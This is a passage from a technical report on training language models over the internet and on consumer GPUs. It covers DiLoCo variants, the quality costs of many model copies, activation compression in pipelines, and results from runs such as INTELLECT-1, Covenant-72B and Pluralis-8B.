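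Developers can't turn all of that saving into bigger models. A bigger model means a bigger file to send, and developers would normally train it on a bigger cluster, which finishes each round sooner and leaves less time for sending. Epoch AI calculates that hiding communication would cut the bandwidth required for INTELLECT-1 about fivefold but allow a model only two to three times larger.

Streaming DiLoCo still requires all nodes to keep the same pace, so one slow or broken machine can hold up the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a Google team led by Arthur Douillard and three colleagues, removes this requirement. Groups of chips, called learners, train continuously without waiting for each other. A central program, the syncer, collects their fragments, averages them, applies the outer optimiser and sends the results back.

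When a fragment is due, the syncer needs reports from only a minimum number of learners, the quorum, which was just one in most of the experiments. Going ahead with a single learner would waste the work of those that are only slightly behind, so the syncer also allows a grace window. It calculates how much time remains before the learners need the result and uses part of this to wait for latecomers. It then weights each learner's contribution by

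tokens processed × (tokens processed ÷ steps taken)

so that a learner counts for more if it has done more work, and for more again if it used bigger batches.

The grace window was essential when the team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on two generations of TPU, Google's own AI chip. The slowest learners ran 18% behind the fastest, and the team added 10% random variation. When the syncer waited for all eight learners, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. With a quorum of one and no grace window, useful work time rose to 100%, but the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding the grace window brought the score back to 37.0 without reducing useful work time.

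The team also simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips, each of which fails about once a year, so that one fails somewhere every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the cluster spent 88% of its time on useful training. A chart in *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google's announcement of the method, compares this with 27% for conventional training. That baseline is weak because it cannot continue without the failed chips. Conventional training that can continue without them reached 58%. Test scores were about the same with either method.

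The most relevant result for scattered hardware may come from a 12-billion-parameter model that Google trained across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training finished more than 20 times as fast as it would have with conventional synchronisation. These connections are ordinary for data centres, but they are 20 to 50 times as fast as the one in the example. The machines also belonged to a single company, and their speeds differed far less than those of an old mining card and a new gaming card. Decoupling the learners doesn't remove the central coordinator either, because someone still has to run the syncer.

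The method suits a pool whose members come and go. The team simulated a daily cycle in which extra learners joined for part of the time. Temporarily quadrupling the number of learners cut training time by 38%, compared with 20% for conventional training, and the model was as good.

### What many copies cost

Copies of a model that train separately drift apart, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. Charles and colleagues measured this effect by training models of up to 2.4 billion parameters with one, two, four and eight copies, tuning the settings for each combination. They then tested their predictions on models of 4 and 10 billion parameters. Every model received 20 tokens per parameter however many copies shared the work, so any difference in quality comes from the training method. The table shows the change in loss (prediction error on unseen text) compared with ordinary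 data parallelism.

| Model size | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 335 million | −0.3% | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

Training a single copy of the model with an outer optimiser works slightly better than ordinary training, because the optimiser's momentum helps even when there are no other copies to average with. Adding copies makes the result worse, but the loss in quality shrinks as models grow.

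These small percentages matter because loss falls very slowly as models grow. In these experiments, it was proportional to the number of parameters to the power of −0.095. Since the number of tokens grows along with the parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, and lowering the loss by 1% takes nearly a quarter more compute. Epoch AI concludes from the same data that going from one copy to eight is like dividing the compute by 1.5. If every doubling of the number of copies reduces the effective compute by the same proportion, 10,000 copies would need about six times as much compute as centralised training, so a network of 10,000 machines would do the work of about 1,700.

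The sixfold figure is sensitive to how one reads the data. At 2.4 billion parameters, the 1.1% penalty for eight copies corresponds to about 1.25 times the compute of ordinary data parallelism. Extending that to 10,000 copies gives a factor of about 2.7. Charles and colleagues also fitted one formula to all their results:

loss ≈ 19.2 × parameters^(−0.0985) × copies^0.0116

By this formula, eight copies need 1.6 times the compute and 10,000 need about nine times. The same experiments therefore support estimates from roughly threefold to ninefold, even if the compute penalty per doubling really is constant.

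Nobody knows whether the formula holds for 10,000 copies of the model. Going from one copy to eight is three doublings, and reaching 10,000 would take more than ten more. Charles and colleagues tried four types of formula, and a different one, with the number of copies in the exponent, best predicted the results they had held back. That formula can't be used for 10,000 copies, because it would imply that bigger models are worse than small ones. They leave the correct form as an open problem.

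The true penalty could be lower or higher than Epoch AI's estimate. The penalty shrinks as models grow, which the fitted formula leaves out, so a very large model might lose less. But the copies have to share each batch, and the best total batch size grew only with about the cube root of the number of copies. If that continued, 10,000 copies would share a batch about 23 times as large as a single copy's, so each would get less than a four-hundredth of what it would have had alone. In 2023, Douillard and colleagues had already described this dilemma, in which the combined batch is too large to be efficient but smaller shares would make the individual workers unstable. The scaling experiments also used only 30 inner steps and did not compress the updates. A network on home connections would need more inner steps and heavy compression, which would reduce quality somewhat further.

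Among the tests here, only the one by Douillard and colleagues used many more copies, up to 64. Each copy took the same number of steps, so 64 copies used eight times as much computation as eight, yet perplexity only fell from 15.08 to 14.95. This is discouraging, but it doesn't show how much of the inefficiency comes from DiLoCo. Together the 64 copies processed about 34 million tokens per step, an enormous batch for a model with 150 million parameters, and ordinary data parallelism would probably have wasted much of it too.

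These estimates all depend on the number of copies, which can be much smaller than the number of machines. If 10,000 machines formed groups of 100 and each group split one copy among its machines, there would be only 100 copies. By Epoch AI's rule, the penalty would then drop from sixfold to about 2.5-fold, provided the machines within each group could work together efficiently.

### Why reinforcement learning suits slow links

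In reinforcement learning, most of the machines don't need to exchange gradients. Each worker downloads the current model, generates attempts at problems, and sends them to a trainer, without needing to communicate with other workers. The trainer, usually a tightly linked cluster, compares the scores of several attempts at the same problem and updates the model.

The machines return very little data. A 10,000-token answer takes up about 40 kilobytes, which a 100-megabit connection sends in a few thousandths of a second. Downloading the model takes much longer. At 16 bits per parameter, a 10-billion-parameter model is 20 gigabytes and takes about 27 minutes to download over the same connection.

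Asynchronous reinforcement learning keeps workers busy during this delay by letting them generate answers with an older version of the model until the new one arrives. Epoch AI reports that developers often allow a lag of two to five updates. If the trainer in the example updates the model every ten minutes, a new version is nearly three updates old when it arrives, which is within that range. A longer lag is risky because the answers come from an earlier model and are less informative about the current one.

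Generating the answers also takes most of the GPU time. It requires fewer FLOP than the backward pass, but memory speed limits how fast a model can write. In INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect increased generation's share of the work further by discarding every group of attempts that had all received the same score, since the trainer learns only from differences within a group. The scattered workers did four times as much computation as the training nodes. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect post-training to suit decentralised networks particularly well.

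The trainer still computes gradients and needs fast connections between its own chips. Reinforcement learning also has to start from a pre-trained model. Unless several workers split the model between them, each must fit all of it into memory, which rules out most gaming cards for the 20-gigabyte model in the example.

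## How can small, unreliable cards train a model too big for any of them?

DiLoCo and its variants save bandwidth but not memory. Every node, or at least every group of tightly linked machines, still has to hold the whole model. Most consumer cards can't, so a pool that uses them has to split the model across them. Training then depends on cards that their owners may switch off at any moment.

### How much memory training takes

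Training software usually stores four numbers for every parameter. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs*, use this count for AdamW, the most common optimiser for language models. The four are the parameter itself, its gradient, and two running averages that AdamW uses to set the size of each step. At 32 bits (4 bytes) each, they take up 16 bytes, so a model with 7.5 billion parameters needs:

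7.5 billion × 16 bytes = 120 gigabytes

This doesn't include activations, the intermediate results that each layer passes to the next and the computer keeps for the backward pass. An RTX 3090 has 24 gigabytes, enough for at most 1.5 billion parameters and fewer in practice. Storing every value in 16 bits would still require 60 gigabytes. *Dissecting the Runtime Performance of the Training, Fine-tuning, and Inference* (2023) reported that servers with RTX 3090 and 4090 cards ran out of memory when training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 without memory-saving techniques, even with small batches.

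An 80-gigabyte H100 can't hold the 120 gigabytes either. Data centres use sharding, which spreads the stored values over several chips that constantly fetch them from each other. This works over links carrying hundreds of gigabits per second, but a home connection is too slow.

### Splitting the model by layers

In pipeline parallelism, each node runs a batch through its own layers and sends the activations to the next node, until the last node compares the predictions with the real text. Gradients then travel back along the chain. The system feeds in many small batches, one behind another, so that the other nodes don't idle while one works.

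A layer of the 7.5-billion-parameter model has about 200 million parameters and needs only 3.2 gigabytes at 16 bytes per parameter. Layers of much bigger models also fit on a gaming card. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024) notes that one layer of Meta's Llama 3 70B takes up about 2 gigabytes at 16 bits, counting only the parameters. With all four values per parameter stored at 32 bits, the layer needs about 16 gigabytes, which still fits on an RTX 3090 with some room for activations.

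Nodes in a pipeline have to send activations for every batch, so bandwidth remains a problem, but it matters less as models get wider. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) calls this the square-cube law and explains it with a simplified model in which each stage multiplies two n × n matrices. The multiplication takes about n³ operations, but the stage sends only n² numbers to the next one. Doubling the width therefore requires eight times as much computing but only four times as much communication.

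The test used V100 data-centre chips connected at 500 megabits per second. The chips spent 18% of their time computing when the model was small, 32% when its layers were 4,096 numbers wide, and 82% when they were as wide as GPT-3's (12,288). A delay of 100 milliseconds, typical between continents, reduced these shares to 3%, 15% and 60%. The connections were more than eight times as fast as a typical home upload. The V100 is also an old chip, and a faster one would spend more of its time waiting.

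Pluralis, a start-up that trains models on pooled consumer cards, gives an example closer to home conditions. Its engineer Snewin, in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, considers a model with 7.5 billion parameters in 32 layers. For a text of 4,096 tokens, with 4,096 numbers per token at 32 bits each, the activation is:

4,096 × 4,096 × 4 bytes ≈ 67 megabytes ≈ 537 megabits

Sending the batch from one node to the next takes 5.4 seconds at 100 megabits per second. With one layer per node, the forward pass needs 31 of these transfers, which take nearly three minutes, and sending the gradients back takes as long. Snewin estimates that an RTX 3090 would need 0.04 to 0.07 seconds to process the batch, so the card would be busy about 1% of the time.

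### Making activations a hundred times smaller

Compressing activations is harder than compressing gradients. When nodes average their gradients, some of the rounding errors cancel out, and error feedback can add what was lost to later updates. In a pipeline, the next layer immediately computes with the inexact activation, and every later layer builds on the result. Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025), in *Subspace Networks*, tried standard methods at 100-fold compression, including keeping only the largest entries, and the models failed to learn properly. Rounding can't reach that ratio, because cutting a 16-bit number to one bit shrinks it only 16-fold.

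The Pluralis team instead changed the model to make its activations easy to compress. Each layer in a transformer, the standard design for language models, adds its result to its input. The activation for a token is a starting vector, which depends on the token and its position, plus everything the layers have added so far. Just before each addition, the layer multiplies its result by a table of numbers called a projection matrix. A subspace network restricts all these matrices so that their results are combinations of the same small set of directions.

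Someone who only walks on level ground can give their position relative to the starting point with two numbers instead of three, however far they walk. Likewise, if every layer adds only combinations of the same 40 directions, 40 numbers describe the total of what they have added. The nodes exchange:

sent = (X − S) × U

recovered = sent × Uᵀ + S

Here X is the activation, S is the fixed part of the starting vectors, and U is a table of 4,096 × 40 numbers that describes the allowed directions. Every node has a copy of U, and can look up S because it knows which tokens are in the batch. Nodes now send 40 numbers per token instead of 4,096, about 100 times fewer. Sending the activation in the example takes 0.05 seconds, about as long as the RTX 3090 needs to compute. The gradients sent back shrink by the same factor.

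Ramasinghe and colleagues call the compression lossless because the receiver recovers exactly what the sender had. But the method restricts the model, since layers can write only within the 40 shared directions and token vectors can change only within them. Training also needs a modified AdamW. The usual version scales each parameter's step separately, which would push the second projection matrix in each layer out of the allowed directions, so the modified version uses one scale for each row of that matrix. The software projects the other matrix back into the allowed directions after every step and adjusts the shared directions about every 500 steps.

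The restriction also limits how other parts of the model can be designed. Snewin reports that Llama-style subspace networks recovered slowly from sudden jumps in the loss. Pluralis fixed this by adding a normalisation step inside attention and moving another to the end of each block. The second change broke the compression, because normalisation multiplies each coordinate by its own learned number, which turns the vector away from the allowed directions. Pluralis had to hold all those numbers at one constant value.

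The argument for accepting such restrictions is that ordinary training seems to produce something similar by itself. Ramasinghe and colleagues found that the projection matrices in a 2-billion-parameter model trained without compression came to rely on fewer and fewer directions. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter subspace network on 64 L4 data-centre cards in four regions of North America, Europe and Asia, over connections of 60 to 350 megabits per second. It learned as fast as the same model in a single region with connections of at least 16 gigabits per second, while the uncompressed version was 13 times slower over the slow connections. In a smaller test, with 640 million parameters and 12 billion tokens, compression slightly improved perplexity, from 12.61 to 12.53.

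An outside test was much less favourable. *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky, 2026) compared models of 150 million to 1 billion parameters trained with and without subspace compression, on equal numbers of tokens. Even 4-fold to 8-fold compression raised the loss by 8% to 15%. If loss depends on compute as it did in Google's DiLoCo experiments, an 8% increase is like wasting four fifths of the compute. The paper's own method, in which each pair of neighbouring stages learns its own set of directions, kept the loss within about 2% of the uncompressed level.

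The choice of optimiser explains part of the disagreement. Pluralis compared its networks with models trained with AdamW, while Janson and colleagues trained their uncompressed models mainly with Muon, a newer optimiser. When they ran the subspace network with AdamW throughout, its loss was up to 26% higher, but that figure reflects the weaker optimiser as well as the compression. *ResBM* (Aboudib, Lopez Portillo and colleagues, 2026) found that Muon trains faster but spreads information over more directions, which makes models harder to compress. A pool on slow connections may therefore not benefit fully from better optimisers.

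Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Pluralis builds networks of this kind and its critics propose a rival method. Snewin also cites a successful outside replication at 1 billion parameters. I think "lossless" accurately describes the transfer between nodes, but whether it describes the finished model is an open question. Aboudib and colleagues, who work for the developer Macrocosmos, claim 128-fold compression without a significant slowdown in learning. They place a small network at each boundary to compress the activation and another to expand it, and train both with the rest of the model. Their result also needs outside testing.

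### Keeping a pipeline running when machines leave

If each stage of the model ran on only one home computer, training would stop whenever one disconnected. Ryabinin and colleagues avoid this by assigning several computers to every stage and choosing each batch's route as it moves through the stages. If a computer fails, the batch goes to another with the same layers. Training can continue as long as every stage has at least one working computer.

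When nodes leave, one stage can have too few while another has too many. SWARM therefore regularly moves nodes from the least busy stage to the busiest, where they download that stage's parameters. In a simulation based on 32 hours of real arrivals and departures, a pool without this rebalancing ran at 83% of the best possible speed overall but only 45% in the last hour. Moving nodes every five minutes raised these figures to 96% and 89%.

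Pluralis extended the design for Node-0, a public run in which more than 1,700 consumer cards helped train a 7.5-billion-parameter model. The system's two main kinds of program are workers and trainers. Workers run on graphics cards, hold a stage's layers and do the calculations. Trainers carry batches from stage to stage and need only an ordinary processor.

Trainers find workers through a distributed hash table, a directory split across many machines. Each worker announces which stage it serves, and trainers look up which workers are available. At first all stages shared one directory, which became a bottleneck as the network grew, so Pluralis gave each stage its own. A few permanent machines still serve as entry points, and a separate program authorises newcomers.

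The trainers measure how long each worker takes to return a batch and send more work to the fast ones. This matters because an RTX 3090 is about five times as fast as a T4, a small data-centre card also used in Pluralis's calculations. The original version of SWARM put new workers at the front of the queue so that trainers could measure their speed quickly. During Node-0, slow machines kept joining and leaving, and each time they joined they got work ahead of faster ones. Pluralis fixed the resulting slowdown by putting new workers at the back.

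Workers with the same layers also have to average their gradients. Unlike DiLoCo, Node-0 does this at every update, and it compresses the gradients 64-fold. Suppose workers A, B and C hold the same layers. Each averages a third of the gradient and sends the result to the others. If B disconnects halfway through, its third doesn't get averaged. A and C continue with the other two thirds and use their own values for B's, so their copies of the layers begin to differ.

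Such failures were common. Snewin reports that some nodes averaged gradients with only a tenth of their peers. Pluralis had given up an earlier averaging method because it needed several rounds and groups of 50 to 100 nodes, far more than a stage usually had. Repeating every failed exchange would have held up training too often, so the team let nodes continue with partly averaged gradients. The system removed any node that failed twice in a row.

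The compression uses error feedback, which made some failures worse. After a failed exchange, nodes stored errors from an average that was never completed. Pluralis added a backup copy, which a node restores if either part of the exchange fails.

Nodes that join mid-run are another source of differences between copies. Each has to download the parameters and AdamW's two running averages, which total 2.4 gigabytes per layer. That takes more than three minutes at 100 megabits per second, and the other nodes may have updated the layer in the meantime. Node-0 allows downloads to start only in the first tenth of a round, when they don't compete with gradient averaging. A new node can start work if its copy is no more than five rounds out of date. Otherwise, it has to restart the download.

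The nodes in a stage average a small selection of their parameters after every five updates. Over time, this limits how far their copies drift apart because of failed exchanges and late arrivals. They don't average AdamW's running averages, which change slowly and would add to the traffic.

Some routine parts of training are also harder when no node holds the whole model. Developers normally limit the overall size of the gradient so that a bad batch doesn't ruin the model, but no node in a pipeline has the whole gradient. Node-0 gives each stage its own limit, equal to 1 divided by the square root of the number of stages. If the stages contribute equally, this has the same effect as an overall limit of 1. Saving the model is also difficult, because the stages may have completed different numbers of updates. Pluralis saves them all at the same clock time instead of at the same step.

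Node-0 shows that a pipeline can survive constant failures, at least when most participants are honest. The system checked that participants ran the right code but did little to detect false results.

### Storing less on each card

Mixture-of-experts models can be divided by expert instead of by layer. In SPES, a method from Zhang and colleagues, every node keeps a full copy of the parameters but trains only the shared layers and its own experts, so it needs gradients and running averages only for those parts. For a 2-billion-parameter model with 16 experts on 16 nodes, memory use fell from 55 to 35 gigabytes per node, which let the team use 48-gigabyte L40S data-centre cards.

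The saving is limited because each node still stores the whole model. At 4 bytes per parameter, 6 billion parameters would fill a 24-gigabyte card even if it trained none of them. Freezing experts also wastes data, since a token that goes to a frozen expert can't improve it. SPES compensates by partly merging similar experts early in training. In a 1-billion-parameter test, this raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 49.0 to 51.0, slightly above the 50.0 of conventional training. The SPES paper describes its 2-billion-parameter run as training over the internet, but the nodes had 17-gigabit Ethernet, so the run is weak evidence of how the method would perform over home connections.

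Offloading moves some of the stored values to the computer's main memory and fetches them when the card needs them. Activations then don't have to cross the network, although every node must still exchange gradients for the whole model. Ryabinin and colleagues compared offloading with SWARM on V100s at 500 megabits per second. For layers 4,096 numbers wide, offloading took 34 minutes to process a large batch and SWARM took 44. For layers as wide as GPT-3's, offloading took 273 minutes and SWARM took 168. Offloading these wider layers also required up to 190 gigabytes of main memory per machine. Offloading is therefore an option for a well-equipped workstation, but not for a mining rig with a few gigabytes of memory and one slow lane per card.

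A computer whose processor and graphics share one large memory avoids this traffic. Long's example is Apple's M3 Max, which can have 128 gigabytes, just enough for the 120 gigabytes in the first calculation. But its memory delivers 400 gigabytes per second, about an eighth of an H100's speed.

### How fast small cards are in practice

The peer-reviewed SWARM paper compares weak and strong cards on ordinary cloud networks. Ryabinin and colleagues ran the same model on 400 T4s and on 56 A100s, using 8-bit activations and reusing each set of parameters for 16 layers to reduce traffic. The T4s processed 17.6 samples per second and the A100s 16.9, so one A100 did the work of about seven T4s.

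With a perfect network, it would have done the work of more than nine. The A100s lost a third of their potential speed to communication, while the slower T4s lost only 8%. With ordinary layers that don't share parameters, the A100s lost 68% and the T4s 54%. In the first test, the two groups together processed 27.3 samples per second, about four fifths of the sum of their separate speeds. The A100 and T4 are both data-centre cards, so the test is better evidence about mixing fast and slow cards than about any particular gaming card.

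Consumer cards in the same room don't need to communicate over the internet. *Dissecting the Runtime Performance of the Training, Fine-tuning, and Inference* found that RTX cards could reach half the speed of the A800 on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 when quantisation reduced their memory use. The A800 is a version of the A100 for the Chinese market.

In *Exploiting Block Coordinate Descent for Cost-Effective LLM Model Training*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a cluster of RTX 4090s by updating one block of parameters at a time, so that only the current block needed gradients and running averages. They report the same accuracy as conventional training at 2.6% of its cost on the same cards. On A100-class clusters, the method still cost about a third as much as conventional training. Much of the saving on 4090s must therefore come from how badly conventional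 training runs on them.

A small enough model needs fewer compromises. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a model whose pre-training and post-training all ran on a cluster of RTX 5090s, which lack NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between data-centre chips. The cards ran at about 73% of their peak speed, with the peak adjusted for the mix of number formats in use. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 2-billion-parameter model needs 32 gigabytes before counting activations, which is exactly the memory of one RTX 5090.

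## What has been trained this way, and how good is it?

Most large models trained over the internet were trained on data-centre chips. Gaming cards played a major part only in runs by one company, Pluralis, and those runs used far less computing power than the biggest ones. The table lists the main runs by date. All are pre-training runs except INTELLECT-2, in which Prime Intellect tuned an existing model with reinforcement learning.

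| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Participants | Hardware each supplied | Compared with central training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 30 sponsors, up to 14 nodes at once | Server with eight H100s | Level with a smaller model of similar compute |
| INTELLECT-2 (May 2025) | 32 billion | – | – | Over 800 nodes | About 64 GB of GPU memory or more | Apparently worse than the model it started from |
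| Node-0 (September 2025) | 7.5 billion | 36 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 303 people or groups | Consumer cards | Loss close to a central run |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | – | Up to 6 × 10²³ | – | Servers with data-centre chips | – |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | About 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Open to anyone | Servers with data-centre chips | "Broadly competitive", according to its developers |
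| Pluralis-8B (May–June 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | 330 nodes, about 60 at once | One card with at least 24 GB | Loss slightly above a central run of the same design |
| Pluralis-13B (September 2026) | 13 billion | 62 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ | – | Mixed, including gaming cards | – |

Pluralis's three runs used about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP in total, less than two thirds as much as INTELLECT-1 and about 8% as much as Covenant-72B.

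### Runs on data-centre chips

INTELLECT-1 is the best-documented of these runs. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a network of up to 112 H100s in five countries, grouped into 14 servers of eight. Thirty sponsors, including companies and individuals, provided the servers. The connections between servers ran at 500 megabits to 4 gigabits per second, 8 to 67 times the home upload speed that Epoch AI assumes.

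Nobody could join the run with a gaming PC. According to Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?*, members of the public could take part only by renting H100s that Prime Intellect had selected, through the company's own platform, for around $20 an hour, so they were in effect donating money for computing time. The run still counts as decentralised if the machines belonged to many independent owners, but it doesn't show what people could do with hardware they already have at home.

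The run lost little speed to communication. When all the servers were in the United States, they spent 96% of their time computing. With servers on three continents, this fell to 83% because each exchange took up to seven minutes instead of one or two. The chips reached 36% to 41% of their peak speed, which is normal for a single data centre.

However, some of the methods that made this possible depend on having a few stable machines. Whenever a new server joined, all the others stopped for 30 to 60 minutes while it downloaded the model. The team had tried letting training continue, but the new servers' first steps caused small jumps in the loss, so it chose the safer option of pausing. The pauses were tolerable because servers joined only every few days. In Pluralis-8B, by contrast, about 19 machines joined on an average day once the run was open to the public, so a half-hour pause for each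 would have stopped training for more than nine hours a day.

Covenant-72B is the largest of the runs for which a compute total is known. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, its 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP correspond to about 1.1 trillion tokens. *Covenant-72B* (2026) emphasises that anyone could take part without permission and that participants used ordinary internet connections. However, each participant needed a powerful server or a small cluster, because the training method, SparseLoCo, requires every participant to hold the whole model. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 72-billion-parameter model takes up about 1,150 gigabytes, the memory of 36 RTX 5090s. Storing the values in 16 bits would still require 18 of them, with fast links between the cards.

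The same calculation gives 640 gigabytes for Consilience 40B, which Nous Research trained on its Psyche network. Nous Research says the network's nodes are spread across data centres. Epoch AI lists Consilience among the three largest decentralised pre-training runs it had found by December 2025. Each run used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. At the upper limit, Consilience would have been trained on about 2.5 trillion tokens.

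### Runs on consumer cards

Node-0 came closest to the popular idea of training AI on other people's gaming PCs. Snewin reports that it ran for just over three weeks and that many of its 303 active participants had connections slower than 100 megabits per second. They contributed more than 1,700 cards, an average of five or six each, so many must have had more than a single gaming PC.

The work was also very unevenly distributed. Only 78 participants contributed more than 10¹⁸ FLOP each, which an RTX 3090 can do in about eight hours at its peak 32-bit speed. The other 225 together contributed less than 2.25 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is under 14% of the total if Pluralis counted contributions by the 6-FLOP rule.

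Despite its many participants, Node-0 trained its model on only 36 billion tokens, fewer than five per parameter. Developers who want the best model for a fixed amount of compute usually aim for about 20 tokens per parameter. The run was a successful test of the system, but so little training is unlikely to produce a useful model.

Pluralis-8B was a much more serious attempt. It lasted 40 days, from 14 May to 23 June 2026, and processed 14 times as many tokens as Node-0. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, report that it sustained about 170,000 tokens per second while machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. (They put the total at 500 billion tokens, while Pluralis' *What is Agora?* gives 531.8 billion.)

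The entry requirements were much stricter this time. A contributor needed:

- a card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory
- at least 80 gigabytes of main memory
- a download speed of at least 200 megabits per second
- a network delay of no more than 80 milliseconds

Machines needed the main memory for offloading. Each one kept AdamW's running averages and the main copy of its parameters there, and its CPU did the updates. Many Node-0 participants would not have met the bandwidth requirement.

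A typical mining rig would have had too little main memory to join the run. No RTX 3090s took part either, although that card has enough memory of its own. RTX 4090s and 5090s made up 55% of the 330 contributed nodes. Another 22% were L40S data-centre cards, and the remaining 23% were RTX 6000 Ada and RTX PRO 6000 cards, which Nvidia sells for professional workstations. Avraham and colleagues call this hardware predominantly consumer GPUs, but only the 4090 and 5090 are gaming cards. By late June, the share of these two models had fallen to about 40% of the machines online, and the L40S had become the most common model.

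The contributors' machines didn't look much like gaming PCs in other ways either. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of main memory, many times what a gaming PC has, and downloaded at 703 megabits per second. Most were probably servers, which fits how Pluralis describes its runs: a mixture of home GPUs, machines from large cloud providers and small operators on GPU marketplaces. A run on consumer cards can therefore consist largely of rented machines, and we can't tell from a card's name whether its owner is a gamer or a business.

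Pluralis also supplied much of the computing power. Its machines ran the first and last of the model's seven stages throughout, and four more worked in each of the five middle stages. Pluralis ran everything for the first 5,000 updates. On 19 May, when contributors were just starting to join, its dashboard showed the company providing 92% of the network's peak speed. Contributors' share rose considerably after that. During a stable period later in the run, the network's total was about 39,700 trillion FLOP/s, including 12,100 from the first and last stages. If Pluralis's machines in the middle stages were as fast as those at the ends, contributors supplied about 44% of the total.

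Pluralis also let only its own machines calculate the averages that kept the copies of a stage alike, because an unreliable machine could have spoiled the result for everyone. Although the hardware had different owners, Pluralis kept control of the run, which Avraham and colleagues say "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes".

More volunteers wanted to join the run than it could accept. Pluralis admitted at most 60 contributors at a time, and the network filled up within two days. Of 612 internet addresses that asked to join, 208 were admitted at least once, with a median wait of 5.8 hours. The admission system was partly meant to keep the number of participants small enough for training to work well, since more copies of a stage can drift further apart. For the same reason, Pluralis did not add machines to the last stage, even though that stage was slowing down the whole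 pipeline.

The network processed about 63% as many tokens per unit of peak computing power as a group of H100s training Llama 3.1 8B. In the middle stages, a typical small batch took 276 milliseconds to compute and 139 to communicate. Contributors' cards were busy less than half the time, partly because Pluralis put more machines in these stages than it needed so that training wouldn't slow when machines left. The 63% figure measures only speed, not any loss of quality.

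Pluralis-13B, in September 2026, tested changes to the system. Activations had previously passed through the trainers, the programs that carry batches from stage to stage, but in this run machines sent activations directly to each other. The run stopped after 62.4 billion tokens, again fewer than five per parameter.

A smaller project, CrowdGPT, is aimed more directly at people with ordinary PCs. Its first model has 657 million parameters, and the four values stored for each parameter take up about 10.5 gigabytes in total, which many gaming cards can hold. CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1* (2026) describes a model released with random starting values, which participants are supposed to download and train together. The released model could not yet produce coherent text, so it is evidence of interest in the idea but not of results.

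### How far behind are the models?

Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that decentralised models did worse on benchmarks than centrally trained models of similar size. They were reluctant to blame the training method, since the developers had mainly wanted to show that such runs were possible. Size is also a poor basis for comparison, because a small company's model may have as many parameters as a big company's but far less training. It would then do worse even if both were trained centrally.

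A fairer comparison uses models trained with similar amounts of compute. Epoch AI estimated INTELLECT-1's score at about 98 on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a centrally trained model from Alibaba, scored similarly with about as much training compute. This suggests that decentralisation did not waste most of INTELLECT-1's computing power. However, INTELLECT-1 has nearly seven times as many parameters, which makes it correspondingly more expensive to run.

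INTELLECT-1 arguably should have outperformed the Qwen model, because it had a more efficient balance of parameters and training data. Training makes the best use of compute at about 20 tokens per parameter. INTELLECT-1 was trained on 100 per parameter, whereas a model with 1.5 billion parameters and the same compute would have been trained on more than 4,000. Yet the two models performed about equally well. Some of the shortfall may come from DiLoCo and 8-bit updates, but Alibaba may just have had better data. The Qwen model also specialises in programming, and Epoch AI's estimate relies on the developers' own reported results. Comparing only two models isn't enough to separate these causes.

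The test of Pluralis-8B was more controlled. Avraham and colleagues trained the same kind of model on identical data in a conventional cluster and compared the losses. The cluster's loss was slightly lower, but the two stayed close. The comparison covers only the first 27,000 of 60,000 updates because the team ended the cluster run early. When many contributors left the public run at once around update 40,000, its loss rose, then recovered within a few thousand updates.

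The cluster model had the same restrictions as the public one, including compressed activations and occasional averaging. The test therefore measures the harm done by unreliable machines, which seems to have been small, but not how much better an unrestricted model would have been. That remains the main point of disagreement between Pluralis and its critics.

The public run ended with a loss of 2.41, equivalent to a perplexity of about 11. The same number of tokens would probably have given a lower loss if Pluralis had planned for a run of 60,000 updates. Developers gradually shrink the updates during training, which helps the model settle. Pluralis had planned this reduction over 154,900 updates but stopped after 60,000, when the updates were still more than 60% of their maximum size.

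The evidence for Covenant-72B comes from its developers. *Covenant-72B* describes the model as broadly competitive with centrally trained models of similar scale and much better than earlier decentralised ones, and reports a similar result for the version tuned for conversation. The claim is plausible, but it depends on the comparison models. Covenant-72B was trained on about 15 tokens per parameter, which is relatively little for its size. Matching other lightly trained models shows that the method works at 72 billion parameters, an important step up from 10 billion. It doesn't put the model level with the best commercial systems of 2026, whose developers use far more compute.

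These comparisons suggest that the small scale of the runs explains more of the quality gap than training over the internet does. The evidence is stronger for servers than for gaming cards, because no large public run has similarly tested the heavy compression that gaming cards need.

### Did decentralisation hold back INTELLECT-2?

INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. According to *INTELLECT-2* (2025), it was the first globally distributed reinforcement-learning run of a 32-billion-parameter model. More than 800 nodes generated its answers. At 16 bits per parameter, the model takes up 64 gigabytes, so a machine with four 24-gigabyte gaming cards could hold it and have memory left for computation, but a normal gaming PC could not hold it.

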